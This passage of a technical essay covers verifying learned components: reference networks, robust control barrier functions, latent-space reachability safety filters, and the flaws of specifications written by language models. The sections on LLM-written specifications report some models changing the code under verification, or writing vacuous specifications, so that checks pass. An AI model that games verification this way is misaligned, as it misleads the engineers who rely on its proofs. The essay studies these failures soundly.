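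The retraining may also make the networks more alike. Networks often fail to learn a desired property from data alone, so *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that can turn a specification into a training penalty. If the specification contains g, the penalty pushes f to copy g's outputs, including g's mistakes about red lorries.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references. The regulator could test g very thoroughly once, and each manufacturer would then prove that its own f brakes wherever g detects a sign. The evidence about g would transfer to each f, and because the regulator supplies g, no manufacturer could choose one that detects almost nothing.

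But every manufacturer's proof would have the same gap. If g misses a new design of stop sign, none of the proofs guarantees that a car will brake for it. The solver also needs g's weights, so the regulator would have to publish them or run every proof itself. Manufacturers who had the weights could train against them, which would spread g's errors across the industry. A reference network therefore seems better suited to setting a minimum standard, one of the uses Xie and colleagues have in mind, than to replacing each manufacturer's own tests on real signs.

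### Which pictures count as realistic?

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and a network's behaviour on static is of little interest. Xie and colleagues used another learned component to exclude such inputs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it usually does this well for familiar pictures and badly for strange ones. If A is the autoencoder and P the property of interest, the new statement is

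if the difference between x and A(x) is at most ε, then P holds for x,

where ε (epsilon) is a small threshold. Without this condition, the counterexamples for the digit networks were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues couldn't find one that looked close to the original data. With it, the counterexamples were much more meaningful, which helps an engineer who wants to repair the network.

The condition determines which pictures the proof covers. If the autoencoder accepts too much, the property is harder to prove, but a proof still covers the real situations. If it accepts too little, the proof leaves some real situations out. For example, an autoencoder trained on summer pictures might reproduce a snow-covered stop sign badly and so reject it. Mangal and colleagues note that nobody knows how to describe mathematically all the realistic inputs and only those. They used boxes instead,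 which limit each internal feature of the classifier to the range it had in the dataset. A box admits many combinations of features that no photograph would produce, and excludes any real photograph with a feature outside its range.

The car can check whether each picture x belongs to a learned input set while it drives, by calculating the difference between x and A(x). If the difference is at most ε, the theorem applies to that picture, whether or not the picture really resembles the training data. If the difference is larger, the car can slow down. Used this way, the autoencoder adds no premise about the world. A poor autoencoder makes the car slow down too often, but it doesn't make the proof misleading. The property P may still contain a learned predicate, for which no such check exists.

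Other learned sets describe how a picture might change. Earlier methods used generative models, which produce pictures from a compressed code, and certified a classifier against changes in the code that correspond to, say, different weather. These methods needed a lot of training data for each kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses captions instead. It moves the model's internal representation of a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, towards the caption "a photo of triangular gyoza". On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answer provably remains "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa".

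The calculation is exact, but it concerns a path through the model's representations. To apply it to food, we have to assume that photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza would follow that path. Yang and colleagues assume that similarity to a caption measures how strongly a picture has the attribute. Their experiments with generated and real pictures support this assumption, but the proof doesn't establish it.

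### The embedding gap

A network receives numbers that mean little to a person, while the requirement concerns cars, signs and distances in metres. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the numbers with proofs about the objects and distances.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a wind blowing across it. A small neural network steers, using the current and previous readings of the car's position. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The proof has three parts:

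1. Any controller that satisfies a certain inequality about position readings keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that satisfies a corresponding inequality about its own inputs and outputs satisfies the first inequality once its numbers have been converted to positions.
3. This particular network satisfies the second inequality.

Proof assistants are good at the first part, and network verifiers such as Marabou are good at the third. The gap is in the second, the conversion, though it is simple in this example. The car's centre line is at 0, the edges of the road are 3 units away, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.25, so readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The software adds 4 and divides by 8, so the range becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. With tens of thousands of inputs, nobody could do the conversion by hand. Engineers would also have to write the specification separately for training,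 for the verifier and for the proof assistant, then judge informally whether the three versions agreed. The Vehicle tool generates all three from one specification written in meaningful units.

This works because someone can write "add 4 and divide by 8". For a camera, the corresponding formula would have to convert a street with a stop sign into pixels, for every street, sign and kind of weather. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method doesn't easily apply to computer vision, which lacks clearly defined criteria of correctness. A specification network works in the opposite direction, from pixels to "stop sign", using a mapping learned in training. Engineers can use it to write the property down, but the embedding gap remains because the proof still depends on the assumption that g outputs "yes" when there is a stop sign.

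### When the camera network overstates the distance

The car's proof also assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, which is the same kind of premise as Reading in the warehouse. A barrier function shows what happens when such a premise fails. For the simplified robot driving towards a person standing still, the rule was v ≤ d − 1. The filter uses the camera network's estimate, d̂, in place of d, so it enforces v ≤ d̂ − 1.

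Suppose the network always overstates the distance by 0.5 m. When the robot is 1 m from the person, the estimate is 1.5 m and the filter allows a speed of 0.5 m/s. The robot keeps moving closer, ever more slowly, and its distance from the person approaches 0.5 m. The barrier calculated from the estimate, d̂ − 1, stays above zero, so the filter's own condition holds throughout.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, correct for this by adding a margin. If the estimate can be wrong by at most ε, the real distance may be as small as d̂ − ε, and the command has to be safe for that distance too. The rule becomes

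v ≤ d̂ − 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.5 m and an estimate that is 0.5 m too high, this is v ≤ d − 1, the rule the engineers wanted. For more complicated systems, Dean and colleagues subtract a margin that depends on ε, the size of the command, and how quickly the terms in the barrier condition can change between states. A computer can still find the closest safe command efficiently.

The margin makes the robot less useful. The robot stops approaching at 1.5 m from the person when the estimate is right, and at 2 m when the estimate is 0.5 m too low. If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the stricter condition. Engineers often relax the condition in that case, but Dean and colleagues warn that the filter may then not keep the system safe.

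In a test of the method, a simulated Segway had to stay upright while its tilt reading was wrong by a constant 0.2. It left the safe region with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and tilt. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 maximum that the robust filter assumed, but the Segway still stayed safe.

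The proof takes ε as given, so somebody has to justify its value. Dean and colleagues relate it to the density of the training data, expecting smaller errors at states with more examples nearby. They derive this from a result that holds with high probability for a particular class of statistical models. They point out that machine-learning research tends to study average error, whereas a barrier needs a limit on the error at every point.

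No useful margin covers a person whom the network fails to detect. Suppose someone stands 2 m from the robot, but the network misses them and reports the distance to the next person, 12 m away. The error is 10 m. A robot with ε = 10 m could advance only while the nearest detected person was more than 11 m away. If nobody else is in the warehouse, the network has no distance to report, and the error has no limit.

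A rack that hides someone from the cameras causes a different problem. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state of the system, but an empty aisle and an aisle with a person behind a rack can produce identical pictures, so even a perfect network couldn't tell them apart. Engineers can allow for this by treating every place the cameras can't see as occupied. That doesn't help when the network mistakes a person in plain view for a stack of boxes.

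The Reading premise therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that the network detects every person near the robot. The other is that it overstates the distance to each person it detects by no more than 0.25 m. The 0.25 m margin in the robot's 3 m threshold covers only errors in distance.

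## What is proved when the world model is learned?

The warehouse cameras show where people are now, but the robot also has to allow for where they could be by the time it stops. The 3 m threshold does this crudely, by assuming that anyone might walk straight at the robot at 1.5 m/s. Some hazards don't allow even a crude formula. Nobody can write equations for how an open bag of sweets will fold when a robot arm lifts it, or for when the sweets will slide out. Engineers can instead train a network on recordings to predict what happens next, and compute a safety filter from its predictions.

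### Finding the states that are already lost

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is a standard way to get a safety filter from a world model. It starts from a failure set, the states that count as harm, and finds the larger set of states from which the controller can't prevent harm. A warehouse robot driving at 1 m/s towards a person standing still 1.1 m away is already in this larger set, because it can't stop before it reaches the 1 m limit.

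The calculation uses two functions of the state s. The margin ℓ(s) measures how far the system is from failure at this moment, which for the robot is d − 1. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from now on if the controller does its best. The two are related by

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, and the maximum is over the available actions. The smallest future margin is either the present one or the smallest one from the next state onwards. If V is negative, failure is inevitable.

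The robot's best action is full braking, so V is the barrier function that subtracts the stopping distance, d − 1 − v²/4. At 1.1 m and 1 m/s, V is −0.15. A safety filter computes V for the state the planner's next action would lead to. If V is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces it with the action that leads to the highest V.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the classical version as a game in which the controller plays against the worst possible disturbance. If the person can walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s, they can cover another 0.75 m while it brakes from full speed, so it has to start braking when they are 2 m away. The disturbance can also represent errors in the equations of motion, if someone knows how large those errors can be.

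The traditional method computes V on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points and eight need 10¹⁶, so engineers often train a network to approximate V instead. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, 2026) did this for a car model with eight variables and ran the filter on a full-scale car near its handling limit. Their network takes the track boundary, the friction and the size of the disturbance as inputs, so one certificate can work on several tracks. The network learned V, but the car model was specified in advance.

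### The same calculation in a latent space

For the bag of sweets there are no such equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced every ingredient of the calculation with a learned one:

- An encoder compresses camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state z.
- A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
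- A failure classifier, trained on images that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe, takes the place of ℓ.
- A value network approximates V by trial and error on predicted futures, which researchers call the model's "imagination" because the robot doesn't move.

The encoder and the transition network together form a latent world model. For the bag of sweets, its latent state had about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid.

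Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compare the filter with an exact solution. Working mainly from images, the filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, and an exact controller can avoid it from all 250.

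Next, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. A red block fell in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it.

The last task used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. To give the filter something to correct, Nakamura and colleagues trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills to 4 of 15, and three of those spills involved a single sweet each. The improvement is large, but with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be from about 8% to 55%.

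The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder matched the new bags to the old ones, while the transition network had no data on how the new bags move.

These results are all measurements. The mathematics guarantees only that a slightly modified version of the equation for V has a single solution for a given world model and classifier. It doesn't show that the value network found that solution, that the transition network predicts real bags, or that the classifier recognises every spill. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances" because errors in the learned parts can combine.

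### Predicted escapes that cannot happen

A latent filter can avoid only the failures that its world model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the car entered the rectangle and then jumped to a safe place. A value network trained on these predictions learns to treat driving into the rectangle as harmless.

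Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data with no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The direction of the error depends on what the network happens to predict where it has no data.

Seo and colleagues address this problem by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. These networks tend to agree only where training data was plentiful. If their disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the predicted step counts as a failure, even if the classifier rates it as safe. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states and from states where it could no longer avoid them.

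They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Latent filter that treats unfamiliar steps as failures | 20% | 72% | 8% |

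The new filter prevented about half of the failures, but it intervened roughly five times as often as the plain filter. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with the new filter than with the plain one.

Seo and colleagues do prove a theorem about the threshold ε, which they set by conformal prediction, the calibration method also used in work on learned barriers. For a new trajectory from the same source as the training data, the theorem gives a minimum probability that most steps will fall below ε. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar and dangerous step, and the prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong. Seo and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as covering one component, not the whole filter.

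*AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), has a similar gap. A user gives the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. Calibration guarantees that a similarity score recognises at least a chosen share of matching outcomes. The filter then applies the calibrated threshold to the value network, but the guarantee doesn't cover that network, and the method assumes its errors are small.

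### Comparing predictions with what happens next

Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement score hardly changed, and Seo and colleagues' filter let the car hit an obstacle.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposed another warning signal, which compares the value network's output with its training target. This signal stayed at zero for several steps on the slippery patch because the output and the target both came from the same wrong world model and so agreed with each other.

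Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It sets a radius from the recent errors, then searches for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction. If that value is still safe, the filter allows the action. When predictions start to fail, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier. On the slippery patch, it steered the car away in time.

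Their theorem limits the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius, assuming that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the settings of their robot experiments, there is at least a 75% probability that this share is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. At 15 steps per second, that term is about 11 percentage points after ten seconds. So the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius at more than half of the steps in a ten-second run, possibly including the steps just before a collision. The actual share may be much lower. The theorem also doesn't establish that the value network is right about the states within the radius, and Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal safety guarantees.

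The experiments give stronger support. A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws under four filters and three sets of conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the world model received its images ten frames late, their filter prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. This is good evidence about late images in this throwing task, but weaker evidence about a warehouse, where there may be different kinds of errors.

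### What the encoder leaves out

Cao and Bansal's filter compares two latent states, so it can't detect an error in anything the encoder has discarded. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a tall stack of boxes, and its encoder keeps the robot's position and speed but not the sway of the stack. The transition network could predict position and speed perfectly while the stack swayed more and more until it fell.

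*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves by construction that a system can have an exact latent model and latent signals that always indicate safety while its physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that works from the latent state can detect the problem.

They also prove that if the discarded quantities settle down by themselves, as the sway of a well-damped stack would, a barrier function in the latent space can certify the physical system as well. The certificate needs two safety margins. The first covers the error of the latent predictions, and Lutkus, Wang and colleagues had already derived conditions of this sort in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025). The second covers how much safety can vary between physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

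These results connect the latent model to the physical system, which the theorems about thresholds and radii do not do. They replace the vague premise that the world model is good enough with two precise premises. But calculating the margins requires the true physical state, which is not known for an object like a bag of sweets.

An encoder that discards too much information can also make a filter refuse safe actions. Suppose that 100 recorded actions look alike in the latent space, and that 99 were safe and one caused a collision. A filter that makes one decision for the whole group must refuse all 100 to refuse the dangerous one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) call the share of safe actions that fall into such mixed groups "overlap". They prove that a filter of this kind must refuse at least that share of safe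 actions to refuse every recorded hazard. The theorem applies to the recorded data and a chosen way of grouping it.

They then compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that only the camera could detect. They calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| How the encoder was trained | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
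|---|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the world model, without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| As part of the world model, with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separately, on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap because they used trained classifiers, which can decide differently within a group. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but nearly half of all runs ended in a collision.

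The filter in the first row met its 2% target across all hazards but accepted 15% of those caused by the block. Its encoder had discarded the block. When Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The average did not show this failure because most hazards came from the walls. In a warehouse, a filter could similarly meet an overall target by reliably rejecting hazards involving racks while accepting many of those involving people.

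### Black-box simulators

All of these filters depend on the learned predictions matching the world closely enough. Whether engineers can prove this rather than assume it depends on what they can compare the predictions with.

Sometimes developers have only a black box, a simulator or physical system that they can run but can't describe with equations. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn simplified world models that a verifier can analyse, and keep estimating how far each model departs from the environment. This requires only the ability to run a simulator. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained in the main corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the training data included no forklifts there. Delgrange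 wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified.

Making an estimate from sampled runs would be a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't cover the states between the samples, so the premise is still needed. The simulator may also be wrong about the warehouse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator relies on its data and on how well it generalises.

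### Learned dynamics and known equations

Engineers may train a network N even when they know the equations of motion f, for example because the network runs faster. They can then prove how closely N matches f. A checker can bound the difference between them region by region, as it does for a neural barrier. If the difference is at most ε everywhere, engineers can treat it as a disturbance of size up to ε in the reachability game. Any system that is safe under N with every such disturbance is also safe under f.

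Suppose N predicts how fast the gap between the robot and a person closes, and a checker has proved the prediction is off by at most 0.1 m/s. The robot takes half a second to stop from full speed, so the predicted gap can be off by at most 5 cm when it stops. With an extra 5 cm of clearance, the proof no longer has to assume that the network learned well. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) is about certifying networks of this kind.

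A similar method works for the value function. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to approximate V and uses a solver to bound how far the network departs from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation anywhere in the region of interest. This bound is then used to limit the error in the set of unsafe states. The value network therefore has the kind of proof that the latent filters lack, but the method requires the equations of motion.

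A certified error bound therefore proves the premise that the network matches the equations, but someone still has to test the Motion premise by measuring whether the equations match the robot.

### Learned rules that people can read

A learned world model can be a set of explicit rules instead of a neural network. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such rules for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose players have to work out both the rules and the goal. A language model writes each suspected rule as a short program and tests it against every recorded move. If a move contradicts a rule, the system has to revise or withdraw the rule before it can continue playing. It later translates the rules into Lean, a proof assistant, and proves theorems about them.

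The proofs most relevant to safety show that something can never happen. In one game, a block has to reach an exit within a fixed budget of moves and other actions. Pan and colleagues set the budgets of two levels one unit too low to win. To prove that these levels can't be won, the system assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or less at the goal, and no action lowers it by more than the amount of budget the action uses. Any win must therefore use at least as much budget as the number at the start. If that number exceeds the budget, no sequence of actions can win. As with a barrier function, a condition on single steps proves a claim about every possible run, including runs nobody has tried.

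Lean accepted an impossibility proof in all six attempts, three on each level, but only four had the right minimum cost. In the other two, the system had proved that a win costs at least 20 units in one case and 47 in the other, when the true minimums were 19 and 36. Both proofs were valid for the rules the system had learned, but those rules were wrong. One set omitted a way of collecting fuel. In the other, the system had attributed a failed shot to its range, when the terrain had caused the failure. Pan and colleagues then told the system only that a lower-cost win existed. Within four more attempts on each level, it had found the faulty rule and proved the correct minimum.

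Explicit rules make such errors easier to find. Pan and colleagues put one false rule into a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find a move where the model and the game disagreed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, and in 29 of 42 when it also received a list of the rules the proof used. A latent world model has no such list, because its predictions come from all its weights together.

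Pan and colleagues also prove that an impossibility result carries over from the learned rules to the game if the rules reproduce every way of winning that uses the least budget, since any real win would then imply a win under the rules. They used the game's own program to generate every position a player could reach within the budget, and checked the proofs' conditions on those positions. This extended five of the six proofs to the game itself, so those five no longer have to assume the premise about the learned rules. The check was possible because the game is a program with a limited number of positions to search.

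A warehouse has no such program. Suppose the robot's model includes the rule "people enter an aisle only at its ends", and a proof uses this rule to let the robot drive faster in the middle. Thousands of hours of recordings can support the rule but can't prove it. The robot can at least test the rule while it drives. In another game, Pan and colleagues secretly changed how clicks worked, and the learned rules flagged all 4,031 test moves as inconsistent. The robot could brake as soon as someone ducked under a rack into the middle of the aisle, and its engineers would know which proofs to withdraw. But the person might already be too close for the robot to stop in time.

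## What is proved when a language model writes the specification?

A specification written by a language model is text, so an engineer can inspect it, just as they can read a list of learned rules and strike out a false one. Given the sentence "the robot must be at least 1 m from the nearest person whenever it is moving", the model returns a formula, and anyone who knows the notation can compare the formula with the sentence. Researchers call this translation from ordinary to formal language autoformalisation.

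The formula can still be wrong. Suppose the model writes that the nearest person must be at least 1 m away whenever the robot *starts* moving. A controller that measures the distance once and then drives for a minute satisfies this formula, and a checker will accept the proof even though the Meaning premise has failed.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Take the requirement "return the list in ascending order". Call the input list x and the output list y. A language model might write

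for all positions i < j, yᵢ ≤ yⱼ.

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets it. An empty list has no two elements to compare, so it counts as sorted, and the proof takes one line.

Suppose we add that y must be as long as x. That excludes the empty list, but a program can now return a list of zeros. We could also require x and y to contain the same values. Given [3, 1, 3], a program could then return [1, 1, 3], which is sorted, has three entries and contains only 1 and 3. The repaired specification has to count:

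for all positions i < j, yᵢ ≤ yⱼ, and every value occurs exactly as often in y as in x.

Each list of numbers now has only one output that satisfies the specification. But if the program sorts parcels by weight, two parcels can weigh the same, and the specification allows them in either order. That's fine unless the one that arrived first has to leave first, a requirement that wasn't in the original sentence.

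Weakness is one of several errors a specification can contain. The same task can illustrate the others:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in ascending order | A program that always returns an empty list passes |
| Vacuous | If the input has more than five entries and fewer than three, the output is sorted | Every program passes, because no input meets the condition |
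| Contradictory | The output is in ascending order and keeps the order of the input | Every program fails, because [3, 1] has no valid output |
| Over-strict | Each entry of the output is larger than the one before | A correct program fails on [3, 1, 3] |
| Copied from faulty code | The output lists each value once, in ascending order | A program that wrongly drops duplicates passes |

Engineers are likely to notice when the condition on the output is contradictory or too strict, because correct programs fail verification. The proof can still succeed with any of the other three errors. It can also succeed when the assumptions contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

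### Specifications that copy the bug

To complete a proof, a verifier usually needs details of the program, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Developers therefore often give the language model both the requirement and the code. If the code has a bug, a specification faithful to the requirement should make verification fail.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether it does. They collected 1,403 short C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems, 903 of which give wrong answers. Three language models each received a problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. They wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and a verifier called Frama-C tried to prove that each program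 met its specification. These are the results for the 903 incorrect programs:

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so the program failed | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the program failed anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled by the bug, so the program passed | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak, so the program passed | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Impossible to classify | 82 | 303 | 116 |
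| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases, an incorrect program passed. The specification followed the program's faulty behaviour in 111 of these cases and was too weak in the other 74. The gap between the two counts is large for GPT-5.5 and negligible for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The labels come from automatic test runs, which agreed only moderately with human judgement. But people who classified 150 of the specifications by hand also found more that followed faulty behaviour (48) than were too weak (27).

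A specification copied from a faulty program is probably harder to spot than one that lacks detail. A reviewer may notice that "the output is in ascending order" leaves something out, but a copied specification can describe the wrong behaviour precisely and completely.

Wang and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode switched off, and stronger models have since appeared, so current rates may be better. When they had the models draft the requirements first and then revise the specification using feedback from Frama-C and a language-model judge, the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and got worse in later rounds.

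One of the correct programs shows why copying the code into the specification makes verification easier. The problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved this immediately, but the proof shows little more than that the program returns the value of its own formula. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it defined the diamond layer by layer, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this definition matched the program's formula. The second specification is closer to the requirement, but a study that measures only how many specifications verify would count it as a failure.

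### What gets lost in translation

A specification can also lose content when no bug is involved. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to prepare 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory. Each model received three versions of every function, one with an English description of the intended behaviour and two with formal contracts, which state what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards.

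VeriFast verified 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs. The models wrote 909 contracts from the English descriptions, and 114 of these were weaker than the description while 43 differed in some other way. When the input already contained a formal contract, the models weakened it in 2 of 1,818 cases. So almost all the weakening happened when the models translated from English. Newer models may translate better, but the English descriptions will be just as ambiguous.

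In 9% of the outputs, the models also changed the program's behaviour or stopped it from compiling. A proof about a changed program doesn't apply to the one the engineer wanted to verify.

### How much does a successful check tell us?

A type checker confirms that a formula is well formed, for example that it doesn't compare a list with a number. It accepts both "the output is in ascending order" and "the output is empty", regardless of which one the task calls for. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran four specification-writing systems based on GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 tasks. Between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that type-checked. This shows that the systems can usually write well-formed specifications, but not that those specifications describe the tasks correctly.

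A verifier checks a program against its specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, all but 749 of them written by language models. Of the total, 22.7% placed no condition on the output, and more than half of those were just the original program with no specification. One combination of prompt and model verified 255 programs this way. In another 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the code.

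Some of the most vacuous specifications came from Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model. It fills in templates and deletes every candidate that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a condition on the input, so these conditions accumulate until they contradict each other. Houdini had the highest verification rate of all the methods tested, but in about nine out of ten of its verified specifications that had a condition on the output, the conditions on the input excluded every valid input.

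Wang and colleagues' counts let us estimate how strongly a successful proof supports a program's correctness when a language model wrote the specification. When the three models were given the requirement and the code, their specifications verified in 18.5% of attempts on correct programs and 6.8% of attempts on incorrect ones. A pass is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the program is correct. Someone who thought a program had an even chance of being correct should raise that to 73% after a pass. The figure is 87% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for GPT-5.4-mini. A pass is useful evidence of correctness, but much weaker than people expect from a proof.

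A failed proof attempt is also weak evidence that a program is wrong, since more than 80% of the attempts on correct programs failed. An attempt can fail on a correct program because the proof search runs out of time, or because the specification is invalid or too strict.

### Trying the specification on examples

The most direct way to compare a specification with someone's intent is to try it on cases with known answers. For the sorting task, it should accept [1, 3] as the output for [3, 1]. The weak specification passes this test and would pass any other that uses only correct outputs. The tests therefore also need wrong outputs, such as the empty list, which the specification should reject.

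*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 such tests of specification writing, built from problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. For each problem, a model writes one condition that defines valid inputs and another that defines correct outputs. The specification has to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases come from Codeforces "hacks", in which one contestant submits an input designed to break another's program. The average problem has 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs.

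Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%.

Writing a specification also seems to be a different skill from writing a program. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 when asked for a Python program instead.

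Testing a specification on example outputs can miss a fault in its condition on inputs. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification by hand that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but its condition on inputs excluded all the inputs it needed to cover. A program could pass verification against this specification and still do anything on those inputs.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that uses examples to repair specifications as well as to judge them. A language model splits the description into small requirements and writes tests for each. One task asks for the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. For [1, 2] the rule gives 1, but the first draft of the specification also accepted 2. VeriSpecGen traced the failed test to the tie-breaking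 rule and repaired only that clause. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on the specification task of VERINA, a benchmark for the proof assistant Lean.

VeriSpecGen gets the expected outputs for its tests by running a reference program, which a language model may have written. If that program breaks ties wrongly, the tests will enforce the wrong rule. A requirement that the model overlooks when it splits the description gets no tests of its own.

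The scores also depend on how many wrong outputs a specification may accept. Misu and colleagues required a specification to accept at least 75% of correct outputs and reject at least 75% of wrong ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications did both. In KAIST's evaluation of Expecto, another specification generator, a specification counts as sound if it rejects more than half of the wrong input–output pairs. "The output is in ascending order" could meet that standard if most of the wrong outputs in the test were unsorted.

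Papers even use the word "complete" differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification complete if it accepts everything valid, while Misu and colleagues call a condition on the output complete if it rejects wrong outputs. Completeness scores from different papers can therefore measure opposite things.

### Breaking the program on purpose

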